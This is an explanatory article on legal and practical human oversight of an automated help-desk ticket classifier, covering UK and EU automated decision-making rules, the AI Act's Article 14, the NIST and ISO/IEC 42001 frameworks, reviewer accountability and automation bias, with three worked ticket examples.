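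Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* lists three conditions for the UK rules to apply: the system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no person is meaningfully involved. Stricter limits remain for special category data, which includes health information. The laptop ticket may contain health information because it mentions the employee's hand.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

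EU data protection authorities have long held that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly expects a person to be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

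By that standard, a review queue can provide meaningful involvement if it holds the ticket until somebody has read it. A notice that treats silence as approval doesn't, because the decision may take effect without anyone having considered it. Audits and reopening windows don't qualify either, because they come after the decision, though a "Not solved" button that reaches a person can help employees contest it.

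When most labels are right, a high approval rate is poor evidence for or against effective oversight. An organisation can make a better case by showing that reviewers see the full request, have time to consider it, can change the result themselves and find errors in blind tests.

Practice seems to fall short even where the stakes are high. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that, after contact with more than 30 employers, the regulator found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026, and Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the final version was expected that summer.

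### What voluntary standards add

Two voluntary frameworks partly cover systems that the AI Act does not regulate. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups its advice under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's AI systems, and an outside auditor can certify compliance with it.

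| Subject | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Use at the example desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners | Document roles and lines of communication | Define and allocate AI responsibilities | One manager owns the threshold and the power to switch automation off |
| Monitoring | Plan monitoring after deployment, including user feedback and overrides | Monitor the system in operation | The weekly blind audit |
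| Records | Keep an inventory of AI systems | Decide when to keep event logs | The original label, score, model version and correction |
| Incidents | Track errors, respond and inform those affected | Plan how to communicate incidents and correct their causes | Restrict access to a misrouted complaint, alert HR and search for similar tickets |

Neither framework sets an acceptable misroute rate or the number of tickets to audit. An ISO certificate covers the management system, so a certified company can still have an inaccurate classifier. A small desk can best use the frameworks as a checklist for finding tasks that nobody is responsible for.

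### Who answers for unreviewed decisions

A human-oversight policy can make a reviewer responsible for errors she had little chance of catching. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person takes the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner's complaint that too many people see oversight as a panacea.

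This could happen at the example desk. If Maria reviews the 950 flagged labels as accurately as the reviewer in the earlier calculation, she still approves about 80 wrong ones a month under her name. If her manager instead asks her to check all 7,050 automatic decisions in an hour a day, she has about 11 seconds for each, compared with the two minutes the audit plan allowed.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the AI Act puts the obligations on organisations, and that deployers must give the people they assign to oversight training, authority and support. Without a named reviewer, an employee with a misrouted ticket may have nobody to contact. On this view, Maria's 11 seconds would be evidence that her employer had not met its obligations.

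*Automation bias in the AI Act* identifies weaknesses in that protection. It argues that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias. Awareness of the bias doesn't give Maria more time, and the paper also considers the duty to enable that awareness hard to enforce.

The reply is therefore strongest when the employer measures what reviewers can catch and adjusts their workload. Article 14 doesn't require this for low-stakes tickets, so the desk has to assign responsibility itself. The desk's manager chose a threshold of 0.60 instead of 0.70, accepting about 160 more misroutes a month so that staff have 1,040 fewer tickets to triage. That may be a good trade-off, but the manager should be accountable for it.

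### Three tickets under the rules

An employee asks for a password reset, and the software classifies the ticket and sends a reset link. The AI Act doesn't list this use, and a reset rarely has a significant effect on anyone, so neither Article 14 nor the automated-decision rules normally apply. The desk still has to verify the employee's identity and protect the account. By contrast, the European Commission's draft treats permanently suspending a delivery courier's platform account as equivalent to ending the person's work.

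The rules are harder to apply to an HR complaint. Software that only sends the complaint to HR is probably not high-risk, because choosing a team doesn't evaluate anyone. It could become high-risk if it also scored the complainant's reliability or the supervisor's behaviour. A decision made by HR staff who have read the complaint isn't solely automated, but the GDPR or UK rules could apply if software dismisses the complaint before anyone reads it.

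These rules don't fit the harassment complaint hidden in the laptop request well. A technician closed the ticket, but nobody made a decision about the harassment. It is debatable whether the missed complaint counts as an automated decision, although the ICO's proposed definition of "decision" is broad. Either way, the employer still has duties under employment law and must keep the complaint confidential.

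In the third case, software gives a difficult server fault to the technician with the best record of fast repairs. This is task allocation based on individual behaviour, and using that record to evaluate the technician is profiling, so the narrow-task exemption does not apply. From 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to a new system of this kind, even if a manager approves every assignment. One assignment is unlikely to affect the technician significantly enough for the automated-decision rules to apply, but a pattern of assignments that determined pay or promotion might. The desk could avoid the high-risk category by assigning the fault to any available technician with the required server qualification.
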